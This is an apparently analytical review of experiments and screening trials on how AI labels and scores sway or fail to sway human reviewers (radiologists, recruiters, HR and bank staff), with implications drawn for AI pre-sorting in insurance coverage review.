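Each of these studies differs from the others in more than one respect, so comparing them can't show whether a category is more persuasive than a percentage, or whether it helps to judge the case first. The pathologists had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier and still moved almost halfway towards the AI's number, but by then they may have forgotten their estimates. That study didn't test a workflow in which reviewers record a decision just before they see the label.

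Only Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure. With a ten-second countdown, the weight participants gave the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a clock on each one. The same is true of an insurer's queue.

Less experienced readers were easier to mislead in all four studies that compared levels of experience. This is partly reasonable, because a beginner who misses 31% of aneurysms should give more weight to software that finds them than an expert who misses almost none. Experience may therefore protect people mainly by improving their own judgment. If so, they need experience with the type of case they are reviewing. A physician with 20 years in family medicine might be close to a beginner when reviewing a request for an unusual cancer drug.

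The pattern may also be less reliable than it looks. The most experienced groups in the aneurysm and mammography studies had only three and five members, respectively. In the much larger chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

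### Underweighting a machine and still being misled by it

That experiment is also the main evidence against the idea that professionals simply defer to machines, because its radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. For the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, the estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, where 1 is ideal. This seems at first to conflict with the finding that radiologists got only a fifth of mammograms right after a wrong suggestion.

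However, the studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, averaged over all its predictions. The other experiments measure how people respond when the machine is wrong. A person can give a machine too little weight in general but still accept a particular wrong answer from it.

Suppose a junior radiologist thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an X-ray shows a certain condition. The AI's evidence, which doesn't overlap with the radiologist's own, favours the condition by 20 to 1 but is misleading in this case. With the weights of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, the radiologist ends up at 54% and reports a condition that isn't there. An ideal reasoner would have reached 91% and made the same mistake more confidently. A senior radiologist who starts at 5% ends up at only 14% and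 correctly doesn't report the condition, while an ideal reasoner with the same starting estimate would have reached 51%.

A wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't prove that the reader gave the advice too much weight, or too little. But underweighting probably can't explain the whole drop in accuracy in the mammography experiment. Its design would have encouraged more deference than that of the chest X-ray experiment. The mammography readers saw a category in the same form as the answer they had to give, so they could copy it. The chest X-ray readers saw a probability for each condition and had to choose a probability of their own. They had also studied 50 examples of the AI's output and figures on its accuracy, whereas the mammography readers had just seen it get ten cases right in a row.

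The probability format is probably not the only reason for the underweighting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation, compared its results with the radiologists' data and found automation neglect in both. Doctors have also neglected written advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

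Averages also hide differences between people. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and the radiologists varied in how much weight they gave it. An insurer's average across 50 reviewers could therefore combine some who ignore a useful label with others who nearly always follow it.

### From laboratory readings to coverage decisions

These experiments show that a label can change a trained professional's decision even when the evidence is on the same screen. An insurer therefore can't prove that its reviewers decide independently just by having a physician open each file and sign the decision.

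The experiments are a much weaker guide to the size of the effect in utilisation management. Even within medicine, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Insurance reviewers also do a different job, comparing a long file with written criteria, often while working to a quota, and they may use the same software every day for years. None of the experiments followed people through months of daily use, when they could learn where a tool tends to fail or could stop checking it.

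Accepting a false result also has different consequences in radiology and insurance review. A radiologist who accepts a false mark usually orders another scan, which feels like the cautious choice. Two readers in the aneurysm study said fear of legal trouble would push them to follow up a mark they did not believe. An insurance reviewer who accepts a false "likely not met" refuses the scan, and whether that feels cautious depends on which mistakes the employer penalises.

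Applying rates from the experiments to the earlier example shows how wide the uncertainty is. In that example, 240 requests are labelled "likely not met", but 80 of them qualify. The hypothetical reviewer who ignored the label would correctly approve about 76 of those 80 and wrongly approve about 61 of the other 160. Now suppose that the label changes this reviewer's mind as often as the language model changed the minds of the 46 physicians. Those physicians were answering medical questions, so the results illustrate a range and do not estimate what happens at any insurer.

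| Effect of the label on 240 flagged requests | If no source seems to support it | If a source seems to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals prevented | 21 | 47 |
| Wrongful denials caused | 6 | 49 |

The label is equally accurate in both columns and differs only in persuasiveness. With the more persuasive label, the insurer avoids 26 more wrongful approvals, but 43 more patients wrongly lose their coverage.

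## Experiments with job applications, documents and other written files

Screening job applications resembles reviewing insurance requests more closely than reading mammograms does. A recruiter compares a written file with a list of requirements, often in a hurry, and can skip parts of the file. Like insurers, employers offer the reassurance of human review. In one survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without it.

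### Whether a better tool makes people read less

People have less reason to check a tool that is usually right, so a better tool could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua makes this argument with a mathematical model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose, for example, a recruiter always judges an application correctly after studying it carefully, but only does so if the tool has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the recruiter studies every application and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter studies none and makes 15 mistakes in every 100.

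To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whether each applicant's maths ability was above a certain threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and Dell’Acqua told them roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, so the results cover the other 32.

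| Help from AI | Tool's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Weaker tool | about 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Better tool | about 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect tool | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the better tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but only 1.4 seconds less than those with no tool, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two tools therefore arose mainly because the weaker one slowed recruiters down. There is no clear sign that the better tool made them read less than they would have on their own. The number of times recruiters clicked to open sections of an application hardly varied.

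This is the most direct test of whether a good pre-score makes people review less thoroughly, but it is inconclusive. The data are compatible with the better tool cutting reading time by up to about a quarter. Recruiters also had little reading to skip, since the 44 applications took about 15 minutes at 20 seconds each. An insurance reviewer has much more to skip in a single 12-minute file. The extra time recruiters spent with the weaker tool fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to 8 in the second, so their additional care may have been fading.

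The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. Recruiters with the weaker tool got one percentage point more of their decisions right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did better on a second measure, which also gave credit for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, but that difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their tools. One tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have affected how carefully people worked.

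Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate in the experiment than recruiters with none, but popular accounts have overstated the findings. In a passage that Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The larger problem for recruiters with the better tool was automation neglect. Collins notes that the tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it.

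Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters followed the better tool 74% of the time and the weaker one 53% of the time. The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the recruiters' accuracy. If it measures simple agreement, they must have rejected almost all of the weaker tool's wrong recommendations, which is implausible for people who judged only 72% of applications correctly without help.

In most of the experiments with clinicians, experience seemed to protect people from wrong advice. Here, recruiters who said they had considerable experience benefited less from the perfect tool, gaining about 11 points of accuracy compared with 17 for the others. The habit of relying on one's own judgement protects against wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of correct advice.

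An insurance file often contains the fact that decides the case, like the note on page 31 about the weak leg, whereas the recruiters had to guess each applicant's maths score even if they read every word of the CV. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that careful reading always gives the right answer, so it may describe insurance review better than it describes the recruiters' task. If so, skipping the reading would do more harm in insurance than it could have done in the experiment.

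### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied decisions in which the file doesn't favour either answer. They recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to do online tasks, and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

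Participants had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49% of the time when they saw no recommendations. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates.

These very large shifts don't show that people had stopped thinking, because using the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker would be enough to produce most of the effect. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not make decisions less accurate. Someone who accepted both recommended candidates and picked the third at random would favour the AI's group every time.

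A label that reviewers follow only in borderline cases can still do harm if it always favors the same side. For example, an insurer's software might tend to label borderline requests "likely not met" when they come from small clinics, whose notes are often brief. A reviewer who followed these labels would deny coverage to patients of small clinics more often than to similar patients elsewhere. Checking the denials one at a time would probably not reveal the problem, because the reviewer could defend each one.

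Doubting the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for a high-status job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that experience of hiring or knowledge of AI hiring tools made a difference.

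When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices matched its preferences so closely that the researchers found no significant difference. In the university's press release, Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results suggest that people largely accepted obvious bias too. When the AI recommended candidates from only one group, participants resisted a little, but for high-status jobs they still favoured that group about 90% of the time.

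### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals were far less willing to follow the AI.

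Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, judged by the sums for hiring and the repayment for lending. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

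Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

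The generic AI still changed whom the professionals chose. They tended to favour women without AI, lost that preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. This explains why the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination, even though the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote of the same experiment that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice".

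An AI can change a group's decisions even when people in the group often disagree with it, because small effects in the same direction add up. Suppose that professionals compare 100 pairs of job candidates, each with a man and a woman, and would choose the woman in 52 pairs on their own. If the AI changes five of those choices, they choose the woman in 47. No individual appears to defer to the AI, but the group now chooses the man more often. Similarly, an insurer's reviewers could often disagree with its software, and the software could still change the denial rate.

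The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, so the experiment can't show whether AI makes people read less. The applicants also differed in ways that the professionals cared about, while the candidates in the CV experiment were equally qualified. The gap between 55% here and 90% in the CV experiment therefore doesn't show that professionals are harder to influence than online participants.

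### When correcting the machine takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people correct a machine less often when doing so takes extra work. The 2,784 participants, recruited through Prolific, checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

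The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the experiment for two findings. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Both findings hold, but they are easy to misinterpret.

Beck and colleagues found that the extra work made people less likely to reject any figure, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

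In insurance, that shift could cause more patients to wrongly lose coverage, even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. Reviewers who must write an explanation to override "likely not met" will probably approve fewer requests, both those that deserve approval and those that don't. An insurer that monitored only its reviewers' overall accuracy wouldn't notice the increase in wrongful denials.

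The finding about attitudes comes from the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to answer "incorrect".

Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%. An insurer shouldn't conclude from this experiment that it needs more sceptical reviewers unless its software is wrong about as often as the figures in the experiment were.

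Whether participants caught the AI's errors depended much more on the type of error than on how much work a correction took. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had copied a number from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the written rules about which emissions to count. That low rate is worrying because insurance reviewers spend much of their time applying written rules. But every participant saw the AI's figures, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI and how many because the rules were hard.

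Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and found that this didn't affect how people treated the rest. This slightly weakens the idea that Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were easy to mislead because they had just seen ten correct suggestions, though three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust.

### Whether people would defer less if more were at stake

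One objection to these experiments is that people paid a few dollars online have little reason to care whether an invented candidate gets an interview. A nurse or physician who can deny a real patient's scan might be more careful.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, provide some support for this. They reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions, including many that explain their recommendations. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Three of the studies that did find it had also tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence was much weaker than the rest. Most of the others used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.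 (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so these counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants deferred because they had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. However, experts also know more about the task than online workers do, which could explain the difference just as well.

The direct tests of incentives give the objection little support. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. Agarwal and colleagues offered radiologists a larger bonus, which didn't make a significant difference either. These tests aren't decisive, because Beck and colleagues' bonus was only 75 pence and few people could win it, and a bonus of any size is a very different incentive from the prospect of harming a patient. But if low effort were the main cause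 of deference, we might expect even modest rewards to help somewhat.

The two professional samples in this section partly fit the survey's pattern. Dell'Acqua's recruiters believed they were screening applicants for a real client, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals could earn more by choosing well. Both groups followed good advice too little. So experiments with online workers probably do exaggerate how often professionals simply copy a machine's answer.

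AI can influence professionals too. The generic AI changed the choices of bankers and recruiters even though they mostly ignored it, and in the medical experiments wrong advice misled many of the radiologists and physicians, even on tasks close to their own work. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) also cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. None of these professionals was deciding a real case, so the experiments can't show how real consequences would affect their decisions.

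Real consequences may push reviewers in different directions. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's professionals, participants said their role was to represent their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. An insurance reviewer has more at stake than an online worker, but part of that stake is closing enough cases and staying out of trouble with a supervisor. An online worker who earns a fixed fee and wants to finish quickly may be a fair stand-in for a reviewer with 60 cases to close by the end of the day.

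## What happens when screening lists are sorted by AI

Breast screening radiologists decide real cases, unlike the people in those experiments, and several countries have tested having AI sort the mammograms first. Screening programmes also learn about many of the cancers they miss, because some women develop symptoms before their next screening. Breast screening is therefore the best-measured example of sorting before human review.

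Many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. In Germany, if either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall her for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading because it catches more cancers, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so most of the work goes into reading healthy women's mammograms.

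### Three ways to use AI in screening

AI can act as a second reader of mammograms, replacing one of the two radiologists. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in that trial didn't see the AI's results while reading. The AI therefore could not bias their first judgement.

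AI can also mark suspicious areas on screen while the radiologist reads. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, this raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing how many were recalled. It doesn't necessarily save time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European practice recommendations, describes a study in which reading an exam took 146 seconds without the AI and 149 with it.

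The third use is sorting, where the AI's score determines how much human attention a mammogram gets. This use is the most similar to an insurer's pre-sorted queue. The two largest studies of sorting, in Germany and Sweden, sorted mammograms in different ways, and both combined sorting with some form of on-screen help.

### The "normal" tag in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, took place within the national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software scored how suspicious each exam looked and tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist still had to read each of these exams, but a separate tab showed only them, one after another, to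 speed up reading.

For the most suspicious 1.5% of exams, the software provided what the study calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the exam without any marks. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The remaining exams got neither a tag nor an alert.

Because the alert came after the first reading, it couldn't shape the radiologist's first impression. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers, so some of the rejections may have been automation neglect.

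Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. Obviously healthy mammograms take less time to read even without a tag, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not tell whether the tag itself made radiologists spend less time. The mean for tagged exams was 39 seconds, far above the median, which suggests that radiologists spent much longer on some of them.

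The case for spending less time on these exams is strong. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged exams. At 39 seconds each, reading them all once would take almost 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, or 95 for every cancer found, compared with about six among the untagged exams.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. However, neither detection figure includes cancers that the software and both radiologists missed. Finding those takes two to three years of follow-up, which the study had not yet completed.

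### When radiologists choose which exams to read with AI

In the main result, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But these figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a great deal.

Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI-supported viewer or their usual software, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing, and some read all the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

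They had practical reasons for switching. For part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, which is useful for suspicious exams. Consensus conferences also ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. Switching left the control group with a larger share of the difficult exams, and therefore of the cancers.

| Exams | Cancers found per 1,000, AI group | Cancers found per 1,000, control group | Recalls per 1,000, AI group | Recalls per 1,000, control group |
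|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12 | 11 |
| Not tagged | 15.7 | 12.5 | 92 | 70 |
| All, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44 | 38 |

The AI group's detection advantage looks small overall but large among the untagged exams, which contain nearly all the cancers. So the selection problem hid some of the benefit, and correcting for it was reasonable.

The result for recalls is less certain. The AI group recalled more women in both rows, yet its adjusted recall rate is slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read the exam, so the reversal must come mainly from differences between radiologists. The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on how well the statistical model handled those differences. As a check, the researchers applied the same model to a placebo intervention and found almost no effect on detection (0.8%),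 but the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

The top row of the table bears most directly on automation bias. If the AI group had found cancers in tagged exams at the control group's rate, it would have found 36 instead of 20. The tag may have led radiologists to overlook cancers. The gap could also have arisen if radiologists who noticed something odd in a tagged exam switched to their usual software before submitting the report, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. The numbers are small enough that chance may have contributed too. Even on the worst interpretation, the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers in a group where the safety net preceded 204 diagnoses.

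Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" for a good purpose, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The unadjusted figures show no sign of this, since radiologists recalled slightly more women with tagged exams in the AI group.

An insurer that let its nurses choose when to use an AI tool would have the same selection problem. If the nurses used it mainly for simple requests, AI-assisted requests would have a low denial rate even if the tool made nurses more likely to deny any given request.

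### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

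| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did so.

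An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Reading 1,000 exams twice takes 2,000 readings. If 900 of those exams need one radiologist and 100 need two, the total falls to 1,100, a 45% reduction that is close to the reported figure.

The most quoted result is the rise in the share of cancers detected at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but it slightly overstates the AI's benefit. That share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds another cancer, even a slow-growing one that might never have caused harm. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found many of the additional cancers anyway, though finding them earlier could still be valuable, and some may have been harmless.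 The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is evidence against the additional cancers being harmless.

Interval cancers are the better test of whether less reading caused harm, and MASAI found no sign that it did. But the trial tested sorting and on-screen marks together, so it can't show how carefully radiologists working alone read the low-scoring exams. They might have read less carefully, with the marks more than compensating.

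Exams with lower scores can still contain cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version of the software used in MASAI, when applied to past mammograms, gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 45% of interval cancers. A programme that skipped every exam scoring below 10 would have missed the rest. An earlier feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, estimated that skipping exams with scores of 5 or below would cut reading by 47% but exclude 7% of cancers. MASAI saved almost as much reading while still having a person look at every exam.

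Radiologists' overall workload would fall by less than 44%. In Norway, reading screening mammograms took up only 9% of breast radiologists' working days in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Halving that reading time would free less than 5% of their working time.

### How the mix of cases changes the reading

Sorting also changes the mix of cases in each pile, and neither trial isolated the effect of that change. To study the prevalence effect, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had been diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them without being told how common cancer was, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI's score and marks. The researchers compared the results with other radiologists' decisions about the same women during ordinary screening.

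| Who read the mammograms | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously became more willing to report it. That probably explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. Under the standard signal detection model, readers who started at the original radiologists' level and only lowered their threshold would have caught 81% of cancers while raising false alarms for about 6% of healthy women. The study radiologists raised false alarms for 33%. They lacked the earlier mammograms and medical histories that the original radiologists could consult, and their false alarms would not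 bring any woman back for tests. Both differences could have added false alarms.

The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because the same radiologists read the same images. With the AI, they raised false alarms for 53 healthy women instead of 124, but they caught 23 fewer cancers. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. That threshold was too high for a list in which half the women had cancer, and using the AI moved the radiologists' own thresholds closer to it. Similarly, a tool tuned on all of an insurer's requests might give poor guidance to reviewers who see only the pended ones.

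In their individual readings, radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's information and added one only six times. In 57 of the 168 withdrawals, the woman had cancer. All but seven withdrawals were for findings the radiologist had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Radiologists rarely gave up a strong suspicion, which fits the earlier point that a machine's score should matter most in borderline cases.

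The radiologists also read faster with the AI, taking 13 seconds per exam instead of 21. Some of the speedup could be from practice, since they had all seen the images before.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that people call automation bias. The first, which their study mostly shows, is a shift towards the machine's threshold. This shift reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and a programme could use it deliberately. The second is an increase in errors of every kind because people rely on wrong suggestions.

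People can be less likely to judge a document relevant when software has grouped it with other documents that are likely to be relevant. When lawyers have to find every document relevant to a lawsuit, software often chooses which documents people judge next. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people judged the same documents as part of different sets. In one condition, the software filled the set with documents it considered likely to be relevant. In the others, it chose documents at random or those it was least sure about. People judged the same documents relevant 42% of the time in the first condition and 54% in the others.

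So people became stricter about what counted as relevant when a set was rich in relevant documents, whereas the radiologists became readier to report cancer when cancer was common. Perhaps this is because relevance is a matter of degree, so people may judge a document by comparing it with the ones around it, while a cancer is either present or absent, even if it is hard to see. Roegiest also reports, in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, that the time people took over each document did not differ substantially between conditions. The make-up of a queue can evidently change decisions without making people read faster, so an insurer that monitored only reading time would not notice the change.

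Coverage review resembles both tasks in part, because it involves questions of fact, such as whether a patient has had six weeks of physical therapy, and questions of degree, such as whether a leg that "gives way" counts as growing weakness. If reviewers followed the radiologists' pattern, they would deny more of the borderline requests in a pile labelled "likely not met". If they followed the pattern in the document experiment, they would deny fewer, because a borderline request looks good next to weak ones.

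### Why the case for sorting is weaker for denials

The screening studies are good evidence for giving some cases less human attention. They don't show that radiologists judge exams independently of the software, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because the German "normal" tag was so rarely wrong. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 exams tagged "normal", or about one in 5,800. Follow-up will add cancers they missed, but a radiologist who accepted every "normal" tag without looking would probably still have missed few. In the invented insurance example, by contrast, one in three "likely not met" labels was wrong, and a reviewer who accepted them all would wrongly deny coverage to 80 of every 1,000 patients.

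The argument applies best to approvals. Most requests deserve approval, so a label saying that a request meets the criteria could be very reliable, and when it is wrong the patient still gets the care. The screening programmes cut back on reading exams that were expected to be normal and gave suspicious exams more attention, with a second reader or an alert and then further tests before any diagnosis. An insurer that followed the Swedish model would have one person review likely approvals and two people independently review likely denials. If its reviewers instead hurry through requests labelled "likely not met", it saves time on the cases where a mistake harms patients most.

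Screening programmes can also find out when sorting goes wrong. A missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it, and researchers can then use a cancer registry to trace it back to the original mammogram. Coverage review has no equivalent. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a scan might pay for it herself, go without it or get better anyway, and in none of these cases does the insurer learn that it made a mistake. Appeals reveal some errors, but most patients don't appeal.

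This makes it hard to validate an insurer's scores. Vara's developers trained their software partly on biopsy results and used later screenings to confirm which women were healthy. The authorisation model that one vendor described to the NAIC learned from clinicians' past decisions. If those clinicians had often wrongly refused a certain kind of request, the model would learn to give such requests low scores, and those scores would be marked correct in a test of how well it agreed with clinicians.

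Insurers also have a financial interest in the decision. A screening programme that misses cancers does worse on the measures used to judge it, whereas an insurer saves the price of each scan it refuses, at least in the short term. Its reviewers may be conscientious and earn nothing from a denial, but the insurer designs their queue, sets the software's threshold and decides how many cases they must close.

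MASAI needed about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up because interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000. Wrongful denials are probably a much larger share of the requests that insurance reviewers see, so an insurer could learn a great deal from a few thousand files if independent physicians established the right answer for each one.

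## Evidence from courts, child protection, visas and unemployment offices

Child protection workers, bail judges, visa officers and employment clerks also decide real cases after software has scored them. Like coverage reviewers, and unlike breast screening radiologists, they rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. For example, nobody knows what an applicant who was refused a visa would have done in Britain. Most studies of these officials therefore measure whether a score changed their decisions, and only some can also measure whether the decisions improved.

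### A fault that displayed the wrong score

When someone phones the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but needs a supervisor's approval.

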